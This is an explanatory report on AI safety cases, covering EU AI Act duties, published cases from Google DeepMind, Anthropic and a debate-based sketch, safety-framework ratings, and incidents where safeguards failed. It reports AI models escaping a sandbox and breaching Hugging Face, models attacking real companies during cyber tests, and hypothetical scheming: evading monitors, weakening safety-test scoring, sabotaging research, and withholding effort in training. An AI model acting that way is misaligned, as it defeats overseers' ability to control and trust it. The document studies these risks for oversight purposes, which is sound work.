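The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. For a system, it relies on the "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents all help define this purpose, so if a supplier advertises the sorter for emergencies, emergency use is part of its intended purpose even if the manual omits it.

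The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, require providers to assess risks under the intended purpose and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning other uses that predictable human behaviour could lead to. The high-risk list includes emergency triage of patients, which might cover the sorter. If it does, the supplier would have to consider the risk that a nurse stops reading at the last flagged message. Once the rules apply, a clinic that set up a general-purpose assistant for emergency triage without the supplier could take on a provider's duties.

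A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act instead requires its provider to inform the companies that build on it. This duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025. It overlaps with a component safety case but requires less.

| What the sorter's supplier needs | What the Act requires from the model's provider | What a component safety case would add |
|---|---|---|
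| Suitable uses | The model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be part of, and the acceptable-use policy | The conditions under which a safety claim holds |
| Abilities and limits | Enough information for a good understanding of both | Test results that the supplier can use in its own argument |
| Failures | No separate list, though some would come under limits | Known ways of failing and how often they occur |
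| Connection to other software | The technical means of integration | The permissions and tools that the safety claim allows |
| Changes | Up-to-date documentation | Evidence for each configuration, and a rule for when it expires |

The provider can meet this duty without arguing that the model is safe in anyone's product. For models that pose "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most capable ones, the Act also requires the provider to assess and reduce large-scale risks across the EU. The law therefore requires a broad assessment of the model and a specific assessment of each high-risk system, but not a safety case that connects them.

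The high-risk rules will narrow the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The sorter's supplier could use this agreement to ask for failure rates and advance notice of new versions, although a small company may have little power to negotiate with a large developer. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty, so a supplier that builds on one may have to measure the failure rates itself.

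## What do published AI safety cases say about their goals and environment?

A supplier that is too small to negotiate with an AI developer has to rely on what the developer publishes. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, and Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Researchers at UK AISI have helped sketch a case that a developer might write in future. Anyone who wants to build on one of these documents needs to find its goal, its system boundary, its assumptions about the environment, and its validity window, which is the period and system version for which its authors claim their case holds.

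### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their case in May 2025, in a paper on testing models for stealth and situational awareness. They claim that an AI model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett's team of six reviewers summarises the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It has two steps:

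1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm. Phuong's team supported the second statement with tests on stand-in tasks. The first statement depends on the environment, because a model needs stealth only if somebody is checking its work. In terms of D, S ⊨ R, the model's lack of stealth belongs to S, and D includes the assumption that ordinary oversight stops any model without exceptional stealth.

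The goal R is to avoid severe harm, but the case does not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The permanent destruction of humanity would count, but a fatal self-driving car crash would not, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. The company left society to judge where the threshold lies between these extremes. Barrett's team replied that society has not agreed on a threshold, so the developer has to make clear which harms its case covers. The team based its own figures on New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, and on a scale that the UK's National Protective Security Authority uses. The reply is convincing because even a provisional figure gives people something specific to dispute.

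The top-level claim covers severe harm of any kind, but the paper mostly discusses harm through scheming. Barrett's team could not tell whether the case also covered harm from a model's mistakes or from an employee who misuses a scheming model. The claim is also stronger in the diagram of the argument, where Phuong's team wrote "could not", than in the abstract, where they wrote "almost certainly incapable" and so left room for doubt.

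The case mostly draws the system's boundary around the model and the people overseeing it. Barrett's team drew a fuller diagram with eleven components, including the software that assembles the model's prompts, its memory, its tools, its access rights, the monitors and the people who approve its work. Google DeepMind's tests examined only the model itself. Of the components they left out, memory could collect facts about the company over many sessions, increasing the system's situational awareness. The surrounding software could also carry out a harmful plan as a series of steps that each look harmless, so the model itself would need less stealth.

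The case gives few details of the environment beyond "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google. Barrett's team found no account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or who would check the results. The missing details matter most for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong's team cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but Barrett's team found little more than a short, one-paragraph argument that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

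The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks let a bad change through without any need for stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike case qualifies. One example is enough to refute "cannot", but it doesn't show how often ordinary checks fail or whether Google DeepMind's are better.

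The safety case covers "immediate successors" of the tested models for four months. The reviewers object that nothing measurable determines when the case expires. The case relies on the models being unable to plan well and understand their situation, but the company is working to strengthen these abilities because they make AI systems more useful. A fixed date can't show when the company has succeeded. Barrett's team therefore wants developers to state which events would end a case or require a new assessment, such as a sudden improvement in test results or a wider deployment.

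Harm can also occur after the window closes. The reviewers describe a model that helps write the company's safety tests and slightly loosens the scoring. This first model does no damage itself, but months later, after its safety case has expired, a more capable model passes the weakened tests and causes severe harm.

Carmakers have a more established way to relate a hazard to its environment. They rate the hazard by severity (how bad the harm could be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether someone can prevent the harm in time). Barrett's team applied these ratings to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Severity was high, because the case is about severe harm. Exposure could also be high if Google used the model to work on Search, Android or Chrome. Controllability was uncertain, because the model might get around its overseers. Exposure and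 controllability depend on facts about the environment that the case omits. The goals also differ, because a single fatal crash would be a serious failure for a carmaker but is too small to count as severe harm as Google DeepMind describes it.

The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for choosing a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving a model's aims are good, releasing its tests for others to use, and being unusually open about possible objections to its case. They considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably succeed at those tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks the tested abilities in deployment.

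The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a real deployment decision, though they did not know whether it had supported one. They attribute its gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind alone. The review took about four person-months, and some of the team had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

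### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes a less absolute claim in its reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. It gives no number for this risk, so RobotCorp could not tell whether "very low" was within its own numerical limit.

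METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the report as covering both internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic also extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. That scope depends on how much a new model differs from the old ones, which is more useful than an expiry date if the conditions are precise. Anthropic (2025) focused largely on the situation up to 20 August, when it finished the draft for its reviewers, and published the report 69 days later.

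Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, uses a threat model in which powerful organisations rely heavily on the model. This assumption is cautious because heavier use gives the model more opportunities to cause harm. The argument also relies on alignment tests, so Anthropic separately claims that the model could not undermine them. The company discusses whether the model can recognise a test and whether the tests are realistic. Both questions are about the environment, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and then behave differently in deployment.

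METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. Readers therefore need to check which version a review covers, as well as which model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR finds the evidence generally clear and asks for more analysis in some places.

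METR was more critical of an argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, which covers several kinds of risk, including the danger that AI systems take over research and development. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the section does not adequately support this claim. That conclusion does not imply that the risk was high. The claim also covers a very wide environment, since it applies to research in any field, and an argument about software research might not apply to biology.

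Anthropic issued another assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It has a separate section on how people deploy and use the model, so readers don't have to search the whole argument for assumptions about use.

The next full report, published on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. It includes an unreleased model, Model 2, which is more capable than anything Anthropic sells. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary with the same title as the report, goes through the report's argument claim by claim.

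For the threat of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, Anthropic divides the risk among three types of misalignment. The first is misalignment that the company already knows about. The other two are unknown and severe: pervasive misalignment would appear in a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances so narrow that tests could miss them. Anthropic writes the risk from each type as a product and adds up the three results:

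> risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm that nobody prevents

The environment affects the last factor most directly, because monitoring and security determine how much harm people can prevent. As an invented example, suppose monitoring is assumed to prevent 95% of the harm from one type, so the last factor is 0.05. If the monitoring turns out to cover only half of the model's work, the factor is actually (0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.525, so the risk from that type is more than ten times the original estimate, although the model has not changed.

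The argument relies heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to work against their overseers unnoticed. The evidence is that in tests they are poor at reasoning without revealing their thoughts and at disguising their actions. thezvi reports that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model with strong covert capabilities could conceal its misalignment from testers and also evade monitoring, so two factors in the product would be too low.

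Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees, because such misalignment would already have escaped detection. This is a good objection, since Anthropic's estimate of this last factor has to assume that the tests have already failed, and in that case the monitoring is probably worse than it appears too. But monitors might still notice a harmful action by a model that had passed its tests, so the objection justifies a lower estimate of the safeguards rather than ignoring them.

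Other objections concern what Anthropic leaves out. Its argument covers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, escape from the company's computers and interference in the decisions of major governments. thezvi doubts that dealing with these eight gives much assurance about routes nobody thought of. Anthropic also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes from the misalignment threat, although much of the harm in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Some of the eight routes involve governments and rival developers, where Anthropic does not control oversight.

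Recent events also raise doubts about the assumptions on oversight within the company. thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet during evaluations and attacked real websites, and that the company noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the safeguards against another of the report's threats, the production of biological weapons. A customer who read only that Anthropic filters dangerous requests would not have known that the filters were off for contractors.

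Taken together, Anthropic's claims about misalignment would support a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was uncertain about the argument. This is a reasonable way to allow for assumptions that might be wrong. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so when thezvi wrote. METR's 2026 reviews covered earlier reports, so they don't show whether METR would accept the new argument.

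### A case that depends on low stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a case for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The goal is that the agent does not sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. People may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so the developer trains the agent through debates, which are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. One AI system argues for an answer, another looks for faults, and a human judge decides the parts that remain in dispute.

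The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

The first three claims establish how often the system is wrong, but not how much damage an error does. If the agent gives 10,000 answers and ε is 1 in 1,000, up to ten answers are wrong. The company loses up to ten weeks of work if each wrong answer wastes a week, but ten errors could be far too many if one of them persuades the company to switch off its security.

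The limit also doesn't restrict which answers can be wrong. A misaligned system could answer 9,990 routine questions honestly and lie about the ten that matter most. The fourth claim therefore has to hold for the ten most damaging errors the system could choose, rather than for ten average ones. If it does, the company can accept a small error rate without knowing which answers are wrong.

The sketch calls a deployment low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the delay before the developer retrains the system. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is therefore at most on the order of ρk/√T, which falls as the system makes more decisions.

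Retraining can stop a system from repeating small errors, but it can't undo a disaster. Suppose one decision can lose at most a day of work, and the developer retrains after every ten decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the total loss is on the order of 1 × 10 × 100, or 1,000 days, which is a tenth of a day per decision. If one decision could lose 10,000 days, the same calculation would give 1,000 days per decision, and the guarantee would be useless.

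The deployment in the sketch is designed to keep ρ and k small. It uses two copies of the system:

| Copy | What it does | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Discusses research plans with the developer's staff | It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors the conversations |
| Researcher | Runs experiments for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper | It works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets after each task |

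These limits are unusually specific. A reviewer could inspect the data centre's connections, for example, but would have nothing to inspect if the limit were only "internal deployment". Buhl and colleagues also restrict the questions to AI research and exclude those that involve value judgements, because they expect people to judge the remaining questions with less systematic bias. They assume that the data centre is secure and that the system is not extremely superhuman.

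The low-stakes claim is weakest on the agent's answers. The data centre has no outside connection, but its research papers still reach people who act on them. If the company uses one false result about safety to justify how it trains its next model, that single error could do great harm. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent can influence the world through exported information. Resetting the data centre doesn't remove a false result from a paper that staff have already read. The case therefore needs a further assumption about the environment, for example that staff independently repeat any experiment before they base an important safety decision on it.

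The first three claims also rest on assumptions. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments in training so that the developer does not reinforce them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. A dishonest debater might also make an argument whose flaw neither system can find in a reasonable time. Finally, the human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough. In existing experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when that advantage was small or absent.

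Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from their sketch. The sketch sets no end date for the case's validity, but its third claim depends on training that continues throughout deployment. If the developer stopped that training, the case would lose its support, even if nobody changed the model.

### Essential assumptions in safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. A framework covers many models and is not a safety case, but it can commit a developer to stating its assumptions in every safety case it writes. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first published in December 2025, revised in 2026).

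One of its 65 criteria is whether a company clearly outlines the assumptions essential to its "assurance processes". These are ways of showing that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm, such as methods for detecting deception. The scores were low:

| Score | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

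Even the highest score was not given for a full list of assumptions. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its assurance processes need assumptions, for example about a model's propensity to misbehave, but did not set them out for each process. Meta received 25% for recognising that deception by a model could make test results unreliable. The criterion makes up only 0.75% of a company's overall rating (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25, the product of the weights at each level).

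The frameworks are also vague about goals. None of the twelve states the risk it accepts as a probability combined with a severity. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, because it regards its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. The undefined "severe harm" in its safety case is therefore consistent with company policy, which doesn't supply a definition either.

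SaferAI checked whether companies track changes in the outside environment that affect risk, such as attackers becoming more capable. Google DeepMind scored 50%, Meta scored 25%, and the other ten companies scored 10% or less. A company that tests only its own models could miss a rise in risk caused entirely by outside changes.

Google DeepMind has also weakened its commitment to keep safety cases up to date. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company promised to update a safety case through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" based on monitoring after release. The company now decides whether a change matters, so it is harder for customers to know whether an old case still holds.

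SaferAI assessed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so its 10% rating does not describe the later policy. SaferAI rated published documents, and a company might list its assumptions carefully in internal ones. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. One of its staff, Henry Papadatos, contributed to both the ratings and the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, so the two assessments are not fully independent, although each gives reasons that a reader can check.

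### The three cases compared

The table uses Anthropic's August 2026 report and only its argument about misalignment.

| | Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Debate sketch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A misaligned model cannot cause severe harm, which the case leaves undefined | The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low | A research agent does not cause unacceptable harm by sabotaging research |
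| Boundary | A model and its human overseers, with little detail about tools, memory or other software | Anthropic's present models, including the unreleased Model 2, and the company's safeguards | Two copies of one system, with monitored conversations and an isolated data centre |
| Main assumptions or claims about conditions | Ordinary oversight stops anyone without exceptional stealth | Models lack strong covert capabilities, and the eight routes to catastrophe are sufficient | The data centre is secure, human judgements are good enough, and a few errors cannot cause a disaster |
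| Validity window | Immediate successors within four months | Present models, with evidence up to 15 July 2026 | As long as training continues and the error rate stays below ε |
| Important missing detail | Who uses the model, and how the oversight works | How well oversight works in governments and at other developers | How staff check research results before acting on them |

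## What happens when an assumption stops being true?

A safety case can lose its support long before anyone revises it. Waymo, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described an incident in which a safeguard depended on a condition that turned out to be false.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

When a power cut turns off a traffic light, Waymo's driverless taxis treat the junction as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car can request a confirmation check before it crosses. In effect, Waymo assumed that these requests would be spread out enough for the company to answer them promptly.

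On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in their requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

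A backlog like this can build up quickly. As an invented example, suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They keep up when 9 arrive each minute, but when 15 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits 15 minutes.

Waymo does not say whether anyone had written down a limit on simultaneous requests. It had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. That experience could not show what would happen when a much larger fleet encountered dark traffic signals across the city.

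Waymo paused its service during the outage. It then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the cars depend less on quick answers, but more on accurate outage information and their own decisions. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. None of the steps Waymo lists deals with this directly.

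### Anthropic's connected test environments

Anthropic assumed that its cybersecurity test environments were not connected to the internet. In these tests, a model searches a simulated network for hidden information. A configuration error left the machines online, and three Anthropic models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic found them only in July, when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

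This assumption was written in the prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told that they had no internet access. But this statement only described the exercise to the models, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the tests, knew that it was false. The statement may even have made things worse, because in two runs a model wrongly concluded that a real company was a deliberate part of the test.

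Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notified the organisations four days later. Checking the assumption would have taken far less work than searching for the consequences of its failure. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each session and cancel the session if the connection succeeds.

### OpenAI's sandbox

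OpenAI assumed that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, would contain its agents during a security test. In July 2026 the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI had recorded what level of model capability the sandbox could contain. Such a limit would have been useful, because a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more capable successor.

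OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* concludes that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new containment system. These trials make containment a claim supported by evidence instead of an assumption, although a failed escape is informative only if the models tried as hard as they could.

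OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, since the company already knew what had gone wrong. A September incident is better evidence. Isolation failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet, but the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

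### Three ways for an assumption to fail

An assumption can be false from the start, become false when the world changes, or become false because of the deployment itself. The clinic needs a different check for each case.

| Cause | At the clinic | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False from the start | The supplier set up the sorter with last year's list of urgent symptoms | A check before switch-on |
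| The world changed | A neighbouring clinic closes, and messages rise from 400 to 550 a day | A daily count |
| The deployment changed it | The nurse comes to trust the sorter and stops reading unflagged messages | A measurement of what the nurse does |

Anthropic's test environments belong in the first row. An alarm that detects changes doesn't help with this kind of failure, because the measurements are wrong from the first day and look normal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another example, from limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the evaluations before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. An assumption that the old evaluations covered every important kind of failure would have been false from the start.

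Waymo's confirmation checks are closer to the second row, since they suited the company's early deployment and smaller outages. The third cause also contributed, because the cars made the situation worse by blocking one another. OpenAI's sandbox is harder to classify because the flaw may have existed for a long time but became dangerous only when the sandbox held a model that could find it.

The third cause is difficult to prevent because the sorter's good performance encourages it. At the supplier's promised limit of 1 miss in 2,000 urgent messages, the sorter misses one about every 250 days. If it flags 40 messages a day, the nurse reads 90,000 unflagged messages in those 250 days to find one urgent message. Most people would begin to skim. A more accurate sorter would give the nurse less reason to keep reading, and the nurse would be less likely to catch the remaining misses.

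The clinic can measure this by planting test messages. Once a week, a staff member adds an invented message that names a listed symptom, leaves it unflagged and records how long the nurse takes to find it. This gives 52 observations a year, whereas the sorter's real misses would give one or two. The nurse should know that the clinic runs these tests, but not which messages are tests.

### Why the clinic needs an early sign

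The clinic needs more than a year of urgent messages to support the claim that it meets its goal of at most 1 late message in 1,000, and it can take just as long to notice that it is missing the goal.

At the permitted rate, the clinic would have an average of 2.9 late messages a year, but by chance it would have six or more in about 8% of years. If it wants a false alarm in at most 5% of years, it can't raise an alarm until the seventh late message. If the true rate doubled to 2 in 1,000, the average would rise to 5.8 a year. The chance of seven or more would still be only about 37%, so the clinic would probably finish the year without an alarm.

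The waiting times of all flagged messages give a much faster signal. The nurse opens about 280 flagged messages a week, compared with 56 urgent ones, and the log shows how long each waited. The clinic can also count shorter delays, such as half an hour, which are more common than delays of an hour. Suppose 5% of flagged messages, or 14 a week, normally wait at least half an hour. If the nurse becomes busier and the share rises to 10%, the expected number is 28.

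| | Late urgent messages | Flagged messages that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or permitted number | 2.9 a year | 14 a week |
| Number after the rate doubles | 5.8 a year | 28 a week |
| Alarm level | 7 in a year | 23 in a week |
| False alarms | About 3% of years | About 1.5% of weeks, or less than one a year |
| Chance of noticing the change | About 37% within a year | About 86% within a week |

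These figures don't account for delays clustering on busy days, so the clinic should set its alarm level from the week-to-week variation in its own records, and that level may have to be higher than 23. The clinic also has to check that half-hour waits become more common before hour-long ones do, as they would if the nurse were gradually falling behind. But if the nurse went home ill, waits would jump from a few minutes to several hours, so the system also needs an immediate alert for any flagged message that has waited half an hour.

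Waiting times also don't show whether the sorter failed to flag any urgent messages. Evidence of those misses has to come from the planted messages and from the urgent messages the nurse finds independently.

### Indicators for each claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, calls measurements of this kind safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. A measurement that crosses its threshold is reason to think the claim is false, even if nobody has been harmed.

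Such an indicator differs from an ordinary performance figure in having a threshold and a link to a claim. Suppose the claim is that a nurse opens every flagged message within 59 minutes. If 39 messages wait five minutes each and one waits an hour and a half, the average wait is about seven minutes. That average would look good in a monthly report, even though the longest wait violated the claim.

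The clinic's indicators might be:

| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse opens flagged messages in time | Flagged messages that wait more than 30 minutes | 23 in a week |
| The nurse reads the whole queue | Time taken to find a planted message | More than one working day |
| The sorter flags at most 40 messages a day | Daily number of flags | More than 40 on any day |
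| The model has not changed | The sorter's answers to 200 fixed test messages, every morning | Any difference from the approved answers |
| Patients write roughly as they did last year | Share of urgent messages that contain a phrase from the symptom list | Ten percentage points below last year's share |

The fourth indicator would catch many unannounced updates by the supplier, but some models give slightly different answers to the same input. The clinic would then need a threshold above this normal variation, so a small change in the model could go unnoticed.

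Lee and colleagues propose software that connects measurements to the safety case. A "builder" would bring results from risk assessments, tests and monitoring into the argument. A government body or accredited outsider would use a "validator" to check the case, and a "registry" would keep the approved versions so auditors could trace changes. At the clinic, a week with 24 slow messages would put the claim about the nurse in doubt. The software would then mark every claim that depends on that one, up to the top-level claim, and alert the manager.

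This would save the clinic from finding the affected claims by hand. But live data can update only what somebody measures. If patients' AI assistants begin to soften descriptions of pain, the measurements in the table might not reveal it. Fresh test results can also make a case look up to date when its argument no longer fits the way people use the system. The software can update a number, but a person should approve any change to a claim or a threshold, because otherwise a busy manager could stop an alarm by raising its threshold.

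### Suspending the claim

When a measurement crosses its threshold, staff should already know what to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a default response for training and testing its more capable models with tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company alerts its safety, security and research teams to likely violations of critical security boundaries. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

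The clinic can suspend its safety claim without switching off the sorter. Suppose 50 in 1,000 urgent messages were late before the clinic had the sorter, and the rate with the sorter has now risen to 2 in 1,000. Returning to the old practice would make patients much worse off. The medical director could declare that the claim no longer holds, keep the sorter running and put a second nurse on duty until someone has found the cause. If the model suddenly changes, however, the clinic has no evidence about the sorter it is now using. Reading messages in order of arrival, with extra nurses, may then be the better choice until the supplier restores the old version.

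Stopping can also create hazards. When Waymo paused its service, it directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves so that they would not obstruct emergency vehicles. A safety case that relies on a pause therefore needs evidence that people can carry it out safely under the conditions that would make a pause necessary.

### Approving a changed model

RobotCorp's draft case, with its three-month window, blocks code from a new configuration until that configuration has passed the company's checks. OpenAI applies a similar rule earlier in a model's life, requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company also prepares safety cases before certain training runs that it expects to significantly increase a model's capabilities, according to Business Today's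 *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. An approval process that began only at release would have come too late for the July incident, which happened during testing.

The clinic doesn't have to repeat all its work when the supplier offers version 1.1 of the sorter. It can go through the evidence and ask which parts depended on the old model:

1. The duty rotas do not depend on the model, so they remain valid.
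2. The nurse's waiting times remain valid if version 1.1 flags about as many messages as version 1.0. The clinic can run the new version alongside the old one for two weeks, without letting it affect the queue, and compare the numbers.
3. The test on last year's messages says nothing about the new model, so the clinic has to run it again.
4. The medical director decides whether to renew the claim, using the new results.

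In the third step, the clinic should compare individual messages as well as totals. If version 1.1 catches two urgent messages that version 1.0 missed, but misses two that version 1.0 caught, the totals are equal. The new misses could still matter, for example if the supplier chose its back-up search phrases to catch the messages that version 1.0 missed.

Repeated use also makes the archive less informative. If the supplier adjusts each new version until it does well on the same messages, a good result is weaker evidence that the version will do well on the messages patients send next year. The clinic can withhold some recent messages from the supplier and use them only for the final test.

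### Lapse conditions in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks AI developers to state in advance what would undermine their safety arguments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Before putting such a model on the market, a provider has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".

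Conditions of this kind could include "the model passes more than a fifth of our stealth tests" or "a customer gives the model permission to change its own monitoring". A date, such as the four-month limit in Google DeepMind's case, would not qualify. The measure does not specify how precise the conditions must be, so a provider could also write "the model becomes much more capable", which would be difficult to check.

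Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions the provider listed has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
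- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last four matter because a provider can list only the conditions it foresees. The fourth also covers incidents at other developers, such as the one that prompted Anthropic's review.

If a provider deliberately changes a model, it must complete a full risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. It must make other updates within "a reasonable amount of time", which could leave an outdated justification in place for weeks. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

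Updating the report does not by itself withdraw a model. Under another part of the code, a provider that finds the risks are no longer acceptable has to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or recalling the model. The provider makes that judgement itself, so if a listed condition occurred and the provider did nothing, the AI Office would have to notice.

Customers may never see the conditions, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the code requires providers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The sorter's supplier could be relying on a model without knowing when its safety argument would fail, even though the developer has already listed those circumstances. The supplier may have to ask for the list in its contract.

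## What standard of success can people who disagree accept?

A year of waiting times can show that 1 in 1,000 urgent messages was late, but not whether that rate was low enough. The medical director might accept it while a group of patients wants 1 in 10,000 and a nurse objects to the whole arrangement. The clinic has to find out what they disagree about before it can look for a standard they would all accept.

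### What evidence can settle

| Subject of the disagreement | Two views at the clinic | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
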